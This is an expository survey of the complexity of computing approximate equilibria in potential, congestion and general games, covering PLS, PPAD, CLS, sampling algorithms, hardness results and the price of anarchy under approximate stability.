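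### Between local search and fixed points

Nash's proof that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium uses a fixed-point theorem, and the class PPAD captures the difficulty of finding such fixed points. Its defining problem, End-of-Line, concerns a directed graph that may have exponentially many vertices. Each vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and two circuits compute the vertices at the other ends of these arrows. Given a vertex where a path starts, the task is to find another vertex where a path starts or ends. One must exist because the graph is finite, so the path from the given vertex must end, but following it may take exponentially many steps.

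Finding an additive $\epsilon$-equilibrium of a potential game, with $\epsilon$ written in binary, is in PPAD, as it is for general games. It is also no harder than a problem in PLS, because any pure equilibrium is a solution. A problem in both classes is probably not complete for either. If it were PLS-complete, for example, every problem in PLS would also be in PPAD, and nobody knows a reason to expect that.

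Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou defined the class CLS (continuous local search) in 2011. The problems in CLS involve finding a point where a continuous rule for lowering a continuous function stops making noticeable progress. John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani later proved that CLS consists of the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2021 that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete.

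Let $F$ be the expected value of the potential when players randomise. If one player changes their distribution, $F$ changes by the same amount as that player's expected cost, and $F$ is linear in each player's own probabilities. A mixed equilibrium is therefore the same as a *stationary point* of $F$, a point where no permitted direction decreases $F$ at first order. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that decreases $F$, stops at such points.

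To prove hardness, one has to go the other way and turn a function into a game. Take a polynomial such as $3xy - 2yz$, whose variables lie between 0 and 1. Each variable becomes a player who chooses "on" or "off", and the probability of "on" is the variable's value. For the term $3xy$, create a resource that players $x$ and $y$ use when they are on, with latency 0 for one user and 3 for two. Its expected contribution to the potential is $3xy$. The other term would need a negative latency, but we can rewrite it as

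$$-2yz = 2y(1-z) + 2(1-y) - 2.$$

The first part is a resource that $y$ uses when on and $z$ uses when off. The second is a resource that only $y$ uses, when off, and the constant does not affect the players' choices. The game's mixed equilibria are then the polynomial's stationary points.

A general polynomial may also contain squares, which are harder to represent because one player's single random choice cannot produce $x^2$. Several players therefore have to represent the same variable, with costs that keep their probabilities close together. Babichenko and Rubinstein's theorem holds even for polynomials of degree five.

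The CLS-completeness result requires $\epsilon$ to be exponentially small. For larger $\epsilon$, players who ignore small gains quickly reach a pure additive equilibrium.

### Stationary points that are not minima

Some mixed equilibria are easy to find because they do not minimise the potential even locally. In a Max-Cut game with two players joined by an edge of weight 1, let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that they choose the left side. The expected potential is $F = xy + (1-x)(1-y)$. At $x = y = \tfrac12$ it equals $\tfrac12$, and neither player can change it alone. But if one probability rises by $t$ and the other falls by $t$, the potential becomes $\tfrac12 - 2t^2$. This equilibrium is a *saddle point*, where some joint changes lower the potential although no change by a single player does.

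If the search must avoid strict saddle points, it is again as hard as local search in general. Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* that this problem is PLS-complete, even for a function of two variables on a square. With many variables, the proof can reduce from local Max-Cut. The points that avoid strict saddles are then corners of the cube $[0,1]^d$, where every variable is 0 or 1 and each player is on one side of the cut.

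A one-dimensional example shows why continuous methods have trouble with saddles. The function $(x^2-1)^2$ has minima at $-1$ and $1$ and a local maximum at 0. A rule that always steps downhill must move left from points just left of 0 and right from points just right of it. If the step varies continuously, it must be zero at 0, so a search that starts at 0 stays there. Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that no efficiently computable continuous rule avoids all such points in general, unless every problem in PLS also lies in CLS.

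The result also applies to games in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and share the same cost. A *local equilibrium* with radius $r$ and tolerance $\epsilon$ is a state in which neither player can lower the cost by more than $\epsilon$ by moving at most $r$. A move changes the cost by at most the distance moved, so every state qualifies if $\epsilon \geq r$. Finding a local equilibrium is CLS-complete for $r^2 \leq \epsilon < r$ and PLS-hard when $\epsilon$ shrinks like $r^3$. For $r = 0.001$, $r^2$ is a millionth and $r^3$ is a billionth.

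### Small gains do not mean a nearby equilibrium

An additive guarantee limits how much players can gain by deviating, but not how far their strategies are from a true equilibrium. Suppose a single player chooses between payoffs of 0.5 and 0.500001. Always choosing the lower payoff is an additive 0.000001-equilibrium, yet the only true equilibrium never chooses it. To rule this out, $\epsilon$ must be smaller than the difference between the payoffs, which can be exponentially small in the number of digits needed to write them.

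With three players, $\epsilon$ may need to be far smaller still. Each player's expected payoff then involves products of the other two players' probabilities, and these products can be chained to square a probability repeatedly. Starting from ½, ten squarings give $2^{-1024}$, or about $10^{-308}$, and $n$ squarings give $2^{-2^n}$. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 2007 that in general three-player games, an $\epsilon$-equilibrium may not be near any exact equilibrium even when $\epsilon$ is doubly exponentially small.

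*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* proves the same for three-player potential games, even when all players receive the same payoff. This was surprising because a potential removes many of the other difficulties. Writing a number as small as $2^{-2^n}$ in binary takes about $2^n$ digits, so a polynomial-time algorithm cannot read the required precision.

True equilibria of these games are nevertheless easy to find, because the input is a table of payoffs that an algorithm can search for a pure equilibrium. The theorem matters for methods such as gradient descent, which stop when each player can gain only a little by changing strategy, because the point where they stop may still be far from any equilibrium.

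### General games: fine precision is hard even for two players

A general game may have no pure equilibrium, so checking every entry of its payoff table may not find one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and then Chen, Deng and Teng, established that finding a mixed equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Finding an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium is still PPAD-complete when $\epsilon$ is only polynomially small, such as $1/N^c$ for a game with $N$ actions per player and a suitable constant $c$. This holds even when every payoff is 0 or 1.

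Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that, for any constant $\epsilon$, there is always an additive $\epsilon$-equilibrium in which both players mix over only a few actions. The proof samples from an exact equilibrium in which the first player uses strategy $x$, the second uses $y$, and the first player's expected payoff is $v$. The first player now chooses uniformly from a list of $k$ actions drawn at random from $x$, and the second chooses uniformly from a list of $k$ actions drawn at random from $y$.

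A given action of the first player now earns an average over $k$ independent draws, whose expected value is the action's payoff against $y$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray, the two differ by more than $\epsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-k\epsilon^2/2}$. The two players have $2N$ actions in total, so the probability that any of them is off by more than $\epsilon/2$ is at most

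$$4N e^{-k\epsilon^2/2}, \qquad \text{which is below 1 if} \quad k > \frac{2\ln(4N)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Some sample therefore keeps every action's payoff within $\epsilon/2$ of its original value. An equilibrium strategy uses only best responses, so each action on the first player's list earned exactly $v$ against $y$ and still earns at least $v - \epsilon/2$. No other action earns more than $v + \epsilon/2$. The same holds for the second player, so neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching actions.

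With a million actions per player and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a list of 3,041 draws is enough, which is about 0.3 percent of the actions. With a trillion actions, the list grows only to 5,804.

The algorithm checks every pair of lists. There are at most $N^{2k}$ pairs, so for constant $\epsilon$ the running time is $N^{O(\log N)}$. This is quasi-polynomial, since the exponent grows only with the logarithm of $N$, but the algorithm is impractical. In the example with a million actions, there are up to $10^{36{,}492}$ pairs.

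*Sharp Bounds for Selector Advice and Oblivious Equilibrium Search* (2026) studies how short a list of strategy pairs can be if it must contain an additive $\epsilon$-equilibrium of every game of a given size. Apart from lower-order terms, $2^{0.35 (\log_2 N)^2/\epsilon^2}$ pairs are enough, or about $10^{4{,}145}$ in the example. The exponent could shrink by at most another factor of four. This lower bound comes from zero-sum games, which linear programming solves exactly in polynomial time, so the list is long because the candidates are chosen without looking at the payoffs.

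### A matching lower bound

No known algorithm for small constant $\epsilon$ is much faster than the sampling algorithm in general two-player games, and there is evidence that none exists. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant $\epsilon > 0$, finding an additive $\epsilon$-equilibrium takes time $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$, assuming that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time (*PPAD-ETH*). The $o(1)$ term vanishes as $N$ grows, so the bound nearly matches the sampling algorithm's running time.

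The quasi-polynomial form comes from the size of the game that the proof builds. An End-of-Line instance of length $n$ becomes a two-player game with about $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$ actions, leaving out smaller factors. If the instance takes time $2^n$, and $n$ is about $(\log_2 N)^2$, solving the game must take about

$$2^{(\log_2 N)^2} = N^{\log_2 N}.$$

The lower bound does not prove PPAD-completeness, because the game is too large to write down in polynomial time. The quasi-polynomial algorithm suggests that finding an equilibrium to constant precision is easier than PPAD-complete problems, and the lower bound suggests that it still cannot be done in polynomial time.

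### What two players can reach in polynomial time

Rubinstein's theorem concerns some very small constant, so larger errors may still be reachable quickly. An error of ½ takes only three steps, as Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou showed:

1. Pick any action $i$ for the first player, and let $j$ be the second player's best response to it.
2. Let $k$ be the first player's best response to $j$.
3. The first player plays $i$ or $k$ with probability ½ each, and the second player always plays $j$.

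The first player uses a best response half the time and otherwise loses at most 1, so the expected loss is at most ½. The second player's action is a best response to $i$, so that player can also lose something only half the time.

Later algorithms lowered the error to 0.382, 0.364 and 0.3393. The 0.3393 bound, by Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis, remained the best for fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached ⅓. Their method takes gradient-like steps to lower the larger of the two players' *regrets*, where a player's regret is the most that player could gain by switching. When it reaches a stationary point, it uses that point to build a better pair of strategies. Examples show that the guarantees of both algorithms are exact, so a better analysis could not improve them.

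*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) lowered the error to about 0.30954 by mixing the strategies found at the stationary point in a new way. Li and Li used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) also gets below ⅓ in games where both players have the same options and payoffs, and finds a solution in which both use the same strategy.

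The guarantees get weaker as the number of players grows. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best error for three players is ½. Extending an algorithm with error $\alpha$ to one more player raises the error to $1/(2-\alpha)$, which gives ⅔ for four players, ¾ for five and about 0.89 for ten. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (2026) looks for algorithms that do better than adding one player at a time, but the guarantees it aims to improve also approach 1 as the number of players grows.

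### Why larger errors do not help with many players

Deng and colleagues proved that this decline is unavoidable if PPAD-ETH holds. In that case, for every constant $\epsilon$ below 1, there is a number of players $C$, independent of the number of actions, for which no polynomial-time algorithm finds additive $\epsilon$-equilibria of all $C$-player games. The proof uses a form of *hardness amplification*, which turns a game that is hard to solve within a small error into a larger game that is hard to solve within almost any error.

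Let $G$ be the original game. In the new game $H$, each of the $C$ players submits a sequence of $t$ complete states of $G$, one per round. Each sequence starts with an equal share of a total mass of 1. In each round, the remaining masses define a probability distribution over the submitted states. Each state's score is the average payoff its actions would earn in $G$ if the opponents drew their actions from that distribution. A filter then removes mass from low-scoring sequences until only a fixed fraction $q$ of the total is left. A player's payoff is 1 if their sequence never lost any mass, and 0 otherwise.

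After $t$ rounds the total mass is $q^t$, and each winner still holds a full share, so the average payoff is at most $q^t$ whatever the players do. If each round keeps 90 percent of the mass, fewer than 1 percent of the players can win after 44 rounds.

For any mixed strategies for $H$, we can run the filter on their average. If in some round nearly all the mass is on states with almost the highest score, the actions drawn from that distribution form an approximate equilibrium of $G$, because no player of $G$ could do much better. If this never happens, every round has more low-scoring mass than the filter removes, so a player who submits a highest-scoring state in every round would keep their full mass and win almost surely. Since most players were winning rarely, they could gain nearly 1 by switching. Any additive 0.99-equilibrium of $H$ therefore yields an approximate equilibrium of $G$.

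The argument uses a large $C$ so that a few players' random draws hardly affect the scores. If $C$ is large enough, the argument still works when a fixed share of players, even 99 percent, may have gains of any size.

The theorem does not apply to some simpler games. If every player has two actions, it is an additive ½-equilibrium for everyone to choose by a fair coin toss, because each player plays their better action half the time. If each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with error arbitrarily close to ½, for any number of players.

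### The PCP theorem for PPAD

Rubinstein's proof borrowed techniques from probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs). The PCP theorem for NP implies that some logical puzzles are hard even if a solution may violate a small constant share of the conditions. An analogous theorem for PPAD concerns *generalized circuits*, which are networks of arithmetic gates that may contain loops. All values lie between 0 and 1, and each gate's output must equal some simple function of its inputs. An assignment that satisfies all gates always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

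Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) show in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that finding an assignment with an error of at most $\epsilon$ at every gate is PPAD-complete for any constant $\epsilon < 1/6$ and can be solved in polynomial time for $\epsilon \geq 1/6$. By the PCP theorem for PPAD, the problem remains PPAD-hard for some small constants $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ even if a fraction $\delta$ of the gates may have any error.

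Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured this in 2016, hoping to use it to prove the quasi-polynomial lower bound on two-player games. Rubinstein then proved the bound another way, as Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues recount in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026). In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved the conjecture in *A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD*, part of the *OpenAI Math Collection*. "Quasilinear" means that translating an End-of-Line instance into the circuit increases its length only by a factor that is a power of its logarithm, so a nearly exponential lower bound carries over.

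The theorem settles several questions that depended on the conjecture. In games where many players each have two actions and interact in pairs with at most three others, finding strategies that leave all but a small fixed share of the players nearly satisfied is now known to be PPAD-hard. Deligkas and colleagues had proved that in a broad class of markets, finding prices at which every buyer gets nearly the best bundle they can afford is PPAD-hard at constant error if and only if the conjecture holds. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) uses the same statement to show hardness at constant error in markets that assign people to places with artificial money.

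Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos found a polynomial-time algorithm that works for any constant $\epsilon$ when more than a fifth of the gates may fail. The theorem therefore cannot hold for such a large share unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls, PPAD-ETH stands

PPAD-ETH is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated in 1999. ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula whose clauses have three conditions each can be satisfied. Trying all assignments of $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{o(n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

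The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model found a $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm for 3-SAT without human input. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents the algorithm, with a proof formalized in the proof-checking language Lean. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation that another model had found independently.

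The refutation would also disprove a strict version of PPAD-ETH. A solution of End-of-Line is easy to check, so it can be described by a 3-SAT formula whose length is linear in that of the two circuits. A $2^{o(n)}$-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore also solve End-of-Line in time $2^{o(n)}$, where $n$ is now the length of the circuits.

Rubinstein used a weaker version of PPAD-ETH, which assumes only a lower bound of $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ on the running time, meaning at least $2^{n/(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c$. The new algorithms save only a power of $\log n$ in the exponent, as Deng and colleagues note, so they do not contradict this version. They also do not weaken Rubinstein's theorem, because the $o(1)$ in its exponent already allows for savings of this size.

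The savings also have no practical effect, because they appear only on inputs too large for any computer to store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) points out that the new algorithms do not lower the exponent from $n$ to a smaller fixed power of $n$, such as $n^{0.9}$. A saving that large would be more serious. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes replacing ETH with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt, which rules out savings of this kind and remains plausible.

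Even such a saving would leave most of the lower bound for games in place. If End-of-Line took time $2^{n^{0.9}}$ instead of $2^n$, then with $n$ about $(\log_2 N)^2$, finding an additive equilibrium would still take time $N^{(\log_2 N)^{0.8}}$, more than any polynomial. The argument would give no useful bound only if End-of-Line could be solved in time about $2^{\sqrt n}$.

The evidence for PPAD-ETH is nevertheless the same kind that ETH had, which is that nobody has found a faster algorithm. ETH lasted 27 years on that basis. The PPAD-completeness results for exact equilibria and polynomially small errors do not depend on either hypothesis, only on PPAD containing some problem without a polynomial-time algorithm.

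### What each digit of precision costs

In a potential game, the bound on the number of moves to an additive $\epsilon$-equilibrium grows like $1/\epsilon$, so reducing $\epsilon$ tenfold multiplies the bound by ten. For the sampling algorithm for general games, the same reduction multiplies the *exponent* of the running time by 100.

| Additive error $\epsilon$ | Potential games, pure | Potential games, mixed | General games |
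|---|---|---|---|
| exponentially small | PLS-complete | CLS-complete | PPAD-complete |
| polynomially small | polynomial time | polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| small constant | polynomial time | polynomial time | quasi-polynomial for two players; not polynomial under PPAD-ETH |
| 0.31 | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial for two players; not with enough players under PPAD-ETH |

The table's entries for potential games allow many players and a compact description, such as a list of latencies, while those for general games assume a fixed number of players and payoffs listed in full. When the payoffs are listed in full, even an exact equilibrium of a potential game can be found in polynomial time, so the comparison understates the difference between the two classes.

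In a potential game, a search that can no longer improve the potential has reached an equilibrium, so the only question is how long it takes. General games have no potential function. In a two-player game, the natural substitute is the larger of the players' regrets, which is zero exactly at equilibrium, but the descent of Tsaknakis and Spirakis can stop while the regret is still large. If the descent always brought the regret close to zero, it would find equilibria with polynomially small error in polynomial time, and every problem in PPAD could then be solved in polynomial time.

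## What is gained and lost by accepting an approximate equilibrium?

Economists and traffic planners use equilibria mainly to predict what players will do. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, argued that many such predictions presuppose that the players, an adviser or the author of a guide to the game has computed the equilibrium. They all have limited time, so an equilibrium is less plausible if it is hard to compute. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, traces this kind of criticism back to Michael Rabin. He concludes that if everyone involved has limited computing power, an equilibrium is a credible prediction only if someone can compute it with reasonable effort.

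The argument applies to people even if they don't think like computers. If real players quickly reached an equilibrium in every congestion game, by whatever method, we could solve any local search problem by turning it into a congestion game and watching people play it. Camara makes the same point about single decision-makers in *Tractable Choice*, arguing that if people reliably made choices that are thought to be intractable, we could use those choices to solve fundamentally hard problems. For players who make one improving move at a time, we don't need an unproved conjecture to conclude that they won't always reach an equilibrium quickly, because from some starting states every sequence of such moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

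Gilboa and Zemel allowed for the exception that a biological system may have a steady state satisfying the equilibrium condition although nobody computed it. But the system still has to reach that state, and if it does so by small improvements, the same exponential bounds can apply.

### How strong is the argument?

The argument shows only that players fail to settle in some games. Hard games need finely tuned numbers, as the results on random noise showed, and Lampis (2021) notes in *Minimum Stable Cut and Treewidth* that local search quickly finds a stable cut in most practical instances. Structure in the game can also make convergence fast. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (2015) considers games whose players belong to a few populations and in which only the total behaviour of each population matters. With a fixed number of populations and actions, the paper's dynamics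 come arbitrarily close to the best value of the potential in time linear in the number of players.

Camara replies that people who object to worst-case analysis are objecting to the standard definition of rationality, which requires an optimal choice every time. If a procedure takes a minute on 99 percent of inputs and a year on the rest, someone who stops after a minute and guesses always finishes in time but is sometimes wrong. For games, allowing such errors means claiming that players usually, rather than always, reach an equilibrium.

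Hardness in general may also have little bearing on the behaviour we observe. Camara cites a result by Echenique, Golovin and Wierman that any finite set of purchases consistent with a rational consumer is also consistent with one whose preferences are easy to maximise.

Players might also start close to an equilibrium, for example if one road has changed since traffic settled. This helps only if the nearby equilibrium is easy to find, and Ganian and colleagues' result on short improving paths suggests that it may not be.

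Moving to approximate equilibria does not automatically answer the criticism. In general congestion games, finding an approximate equilibrium is as hard as finding an exact one, and the same holds in potential games when players need only avoid their worst response. Even a fast algorithm may depend on someone telling the players when to move, as the block algorithm does. The approximate equilibrium such an algorithm finds is a reasonable recommendation for a coordinator to make, but it is no better than an exact equilibrium as a prediction of what uncoordinated players will do. Chien and Sinclair's theorem for symmetric games better supports a prediction because it allows almost any order of moves.

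### Would players stay there?

For an equilibrium to predict behavior, players must also stay at it. In 1980 Roy Radner used approximate equilibria to study how a few competing firms could collude over a long but finite period. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) illustrates the idea with a repeated prisoners' dilemma. In each period, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other loses 1.

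In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last period, the only exact equilibrium is for both players to defect throughout. Suppose both cooperate until someone defects, and defect from then on. For patient players, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last period, which earns 3 instead of 2. If the game lasts 460 periods and payoffs lose 1 percent of their value with each period of delay, that gain of 1 is worth 0.0099 at the start. These strategies therefore form an additive 0.01-equilibrium.

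When the last period arrives, however, the gain is 1, which is half of what the player would otherwise earn. Mailath and colleagues therefore propose measuring each gain when the player could take it. By that measure, constant defection is the only equilibrium for any tolerance below 1.

The same question of timing applies to switching costs. Chien and Sinclair's interpretation, in which a player pays a percentage of their current cost to switch, is convincing if the game is played once. A commuter pays to switch once but saves time every day. Take a driver whose route takes 60 minutes:

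| | $\rho = 1.01$ | $\rho = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible saving per day | 36 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Largest possible saving over 250 days | 2.5 hours | 125 hours |

Many drivers would not notice a saving of 36 seconds, or would not think it worth learning a new route for. A driver would stay on a road that takes twice as long as necessary only if they were unaware of the alternative or if switching involved a very large one-time burden. An approximation factor of 2 can therefore be a poor description of where drivers would stop changing routes, even when it is an excellent result for an algorithm.

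Uncertainty about the costs is another reason to consider approximate equilibria. Suppose each latency in a model is wrong by at most 5 percent, meaning a factor between $1/1.05$ and $1.05$. In an exact equilibrium of the true game, a player's cost in the model is at most $1.05^2 \approx 1.10$ times the cost of any alternative. An analyst who doesn't want to miss the true equilibrium should therefore consider all the model's 1.10-approximate equilibria. Mailath and colleagues prove the additive version of this statement. Justifying $\rho = 2$ this way would require the latencies to be uncertain by about 41 percent.

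This reasoning supports looking at the whole set of approximate equilibria rather than the one an algorithm returns. If the set is large, it predicts little. In the Max-Cut game with latency $wx$, every state is a 2-approximate equilibrium.

### The effect on total cost

Players who tolerate inefficient choices can also raise the total cost. The usual measure of this inefficiency is the *price of anarchy*, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any state. *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, 2008) works out how this ratio grows with $\rho$ for linear latencies.

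Let the latency of resource $e$ be $a_e x$, and let $x_e$ and $y_e$ be its numbers of users in a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium $S$ and in the state $S^*$ of lowest total cost. The total cost of $S$ is $C(S) = \sum_e a_e x_e^2$. Adding up the players' equilibrium conditions, as in the analysis of the block algorithm, gives

$$C(S) \leq \rho \sum_e a_e\, y_e (x_e + 1).$$

For non-negative whole numbers, $y(x+1) \leq \tfrac13 x^2 + \tfrac53 y^2$. The right-hand side is therefore at most $\tfrac{\rho}{3} C(S) + \tfrac{5\rho}{3} C(S^*)$, and rearranging gives

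$$C(S) \leq \frac{5\rho}{3-\rho}\, C(S^*).$$

This is the best possible bound for $\rho \leq 4/3$. For larger $\rho$, other coefficients in the inequality for whole numbers work better. In general, let $z$ be the largest whole number with $z^2/(z+1) \leq \rho$. The price of anarchy is then exactly

$$\rho\,\frac{z^2+3z+1}{2z+1-\rho}.$$

For $\rho = 2$, a game with four players reaches the bound. There are four resources $A_1, \dots, A_4$ with latency $x$ and four resources $B_1, \dots, B_4$ with latency $x/2$. Player $i$ can use either $A_i$ and $B_i$, or the other three $A$ resources and the next two $B$ resources, counting in a circle. If everyone takes the second option, each $A$ has three users and each $B$ has two, so each player's cost is $3 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1 = 11$. A player who switched alone would have a cost of $4 + 1.5 = 5.5$, exactly half. If all four switched together, each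 would have a cost of 1.5, so the ratio is $11/1.5 \approx 7.33$.

The *price of stability* is the total cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any state. It falls as $\rho$ rises because more states count as equilibria. For linear latencies it reaches 1 at $\rho = 2$, because the state of lowest total cost is itself a 2-approximate equilibrium. When a player leaves a resource with $x$ users, the total cost falls by $a(2x-1)$, which is at least the player's cost there, $ax$. When a player joins a resource with $x$ users, the total cost rises by $a(2x+1)$, which is less than twice the player's new cost, $a(x+1)$. No switch lowers the total cost in the state where it is lowest, so no player there can cut their own cost by more than half.

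| $\rho$ | Best equilibrium, linear (at most) | Worst equilibrium, linear | Worst equilibrium, quadratic (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| 1.01 | 1.57 | 2.54 | 9.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.49 | 2.89 | 11.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 4.71 | 20.3 |
| 1.61 | 1.17 | 5.22 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.33 | 36.7 |

The last column comes from the same argument with $(x+1)^2$ in place of $x+1$ and new coefficients for each $\rho$. A tolerance of 1 percent hardly changes the guarantee on total cost, but an approximation factor of 2 roughly triples the bound for linear latencies and nearly quadruples it for quadratic ones.

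The losses are smaller when each player is a negligible part of the traffic. For linear latencies, Christodoulou and colleagues give a worst-case ratio of $4/3$ for exact equilibria, compared with about 1.52 for approximate equilibria with $\rho = 1.1$ and 4 for those with $\rho = 2$.

### Low total cost without an equilibrium

If only the total cost matters, the players may not need to reach an equilibrium. In *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues proved that selfish players quickly reach a state whose total cost is close to the price-of-anarchy bound, even in asymmetric games where reaching an approximate equilibrium can take exponentially many steps.

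The proof uses the sum $\Delta$ of what all players could save, each by their own best response to the current state. With linear latencies, repeating the calculation above with $\rho = 1$ and allowing for these savings gives

$$C(S) \leq 2.5\, C(S^*) + 1.5\,\Delta.$$

So if a state is much more expensive than 2.5 times the minimum, some players still have a lot to save.

Suppose players move only if they can save more than 1 percent of their current cost, and the one with the largest absolute saving moves first. While these players' savings add up to more than 1 percent of the total cost, each move saves the mover more than $1/n$ percent of the total cost. The potential is at most the total cost, so each such move lowers the potential by more than $1/n$ percent. With ten players, ten resources and latencies of up to a billion, there can be at most about 25,000 such moves. Once these players'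 savings total at most 1 percent of the total cost, the other players' savings add at most another 1 percent, so $\Delta$ is at most 2 percent of the total cost. The total cost is then at most $2.5/0.97 \approx 2.58$ times the minimum.

Players with tiny costs in this state may still be able to cut them by a large fraction, so play may continue. The total cost can then rise again, but never above about 5.2 times the minimum, because the potential keeps falling and, with linear latencies, the total cost is at most twice the potential. The cost exceeds the 2.58 bound in only a polynomial number of states.

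Awerbuch and colleagues prove a similar bound without coordination, for any order of moves in which every player regularly gets a turn, if latencies have bounded jumps. The threshold on savings is essential, however. They construct a game with linear latencies in which players respond to every saving, however small, and the total cost is still of order $\sqrt n/\log n$ times the minimum after exponentially many best responses. Each player with a high cost has an alternative that would otherwise have a lower cost, but about $\sqrt n$ other players are using it whenever that player gets a turn.

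Other work also aims at total cost or payoff directly. Syrgkanis, Agarwal and colleagues show in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* that players who follow certain learning rules approach a nearly optimal total payoff, with error shrinking like $1/T$ over $T$ rounds. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013) study in *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy* how a helpful central agency can guide players towards good states in games whose best and worst equilibria differ greatly.

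### Choosing between stability, cost and time

For asymmetric games with linear latencies, the options compare as follows. The factors for the fast methods hold up to a small $\epsilon$.

| What one looks for | Stability factor | Total cost relative to the minimum | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact equilibrium | 1 | at most 2.5 | PLS-complete |
| The state of lowest total cost | at most 2 | 1 | NP-hard |
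| A state of low total cost, by an algorithm | no guarantee | at most 2 | polynomial time |
| A state of low total cost, by selfish play | no guarantee | at most 2.5 | polynomially many moves |
| The result of the block algorithm | 1.61 | at most 5.22 | polynomial time, with coordination |

The third row refers to Paccagnan and Gairing's algorithm. Their matching hardness result rules out a factor below 2 unless P = NP. The 5.22 in the last row covers every 1.61-approximate equilibrium, so the value for the states that the block algorithm reaches may be much lower.

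Stability and total payoff conflict less in cut games, because every selfish move increases the weight of the cut. The maximum cut is therefore an exact equilibrium, but it is hard to find. Starting the method of Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin from the cut that Goemans and Williamson's algorithm finds gives, in polynomial time, a $(3+\epsilon)$-approximate equilibrium with at least about 0.878 of the maximum weight. An arbitrary 3-approximate equilibrium guarantees only a quarter of the total weight.

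Lampis studies the opposite extreme, the lightest stable cut, which is the worst stable outcome of selfish play on a given graph. Every stable cut contains at least half the total weight, and on most graphs the lightest one contains more.

Finding the lightest stable cut is NP-hard even on very simple trees. Given whole numbers that add up to $2B$, we can build a tree in which each number becomes a branch of two edges, both with that number as their weight, attached to a central vertex. In a stable cut, every outer edge is cut, which contributes $2B$, and at least half of the weight at the centre is cut, which adds at least $B$. A stable cut of weight $3B$ therefore exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding this is NP-complete.

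Allowing a little instability makes the problem easier. For graphs that resemble trees, as measured by their *treewidth*, Lampis gives an algorithm that finds a $(1+\epsilon)$-approximate equilibrium no heavier than the lightest stable cut. For a fixed treewidth, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph and in $1/\epsilon$. Dividing the weight of the maximum cut by the weight of this approximate equilibrium gives an upper bound on the game's price of anarchy. The bound may be too high, because the approximate equilibrium can be lighter than every exact one.
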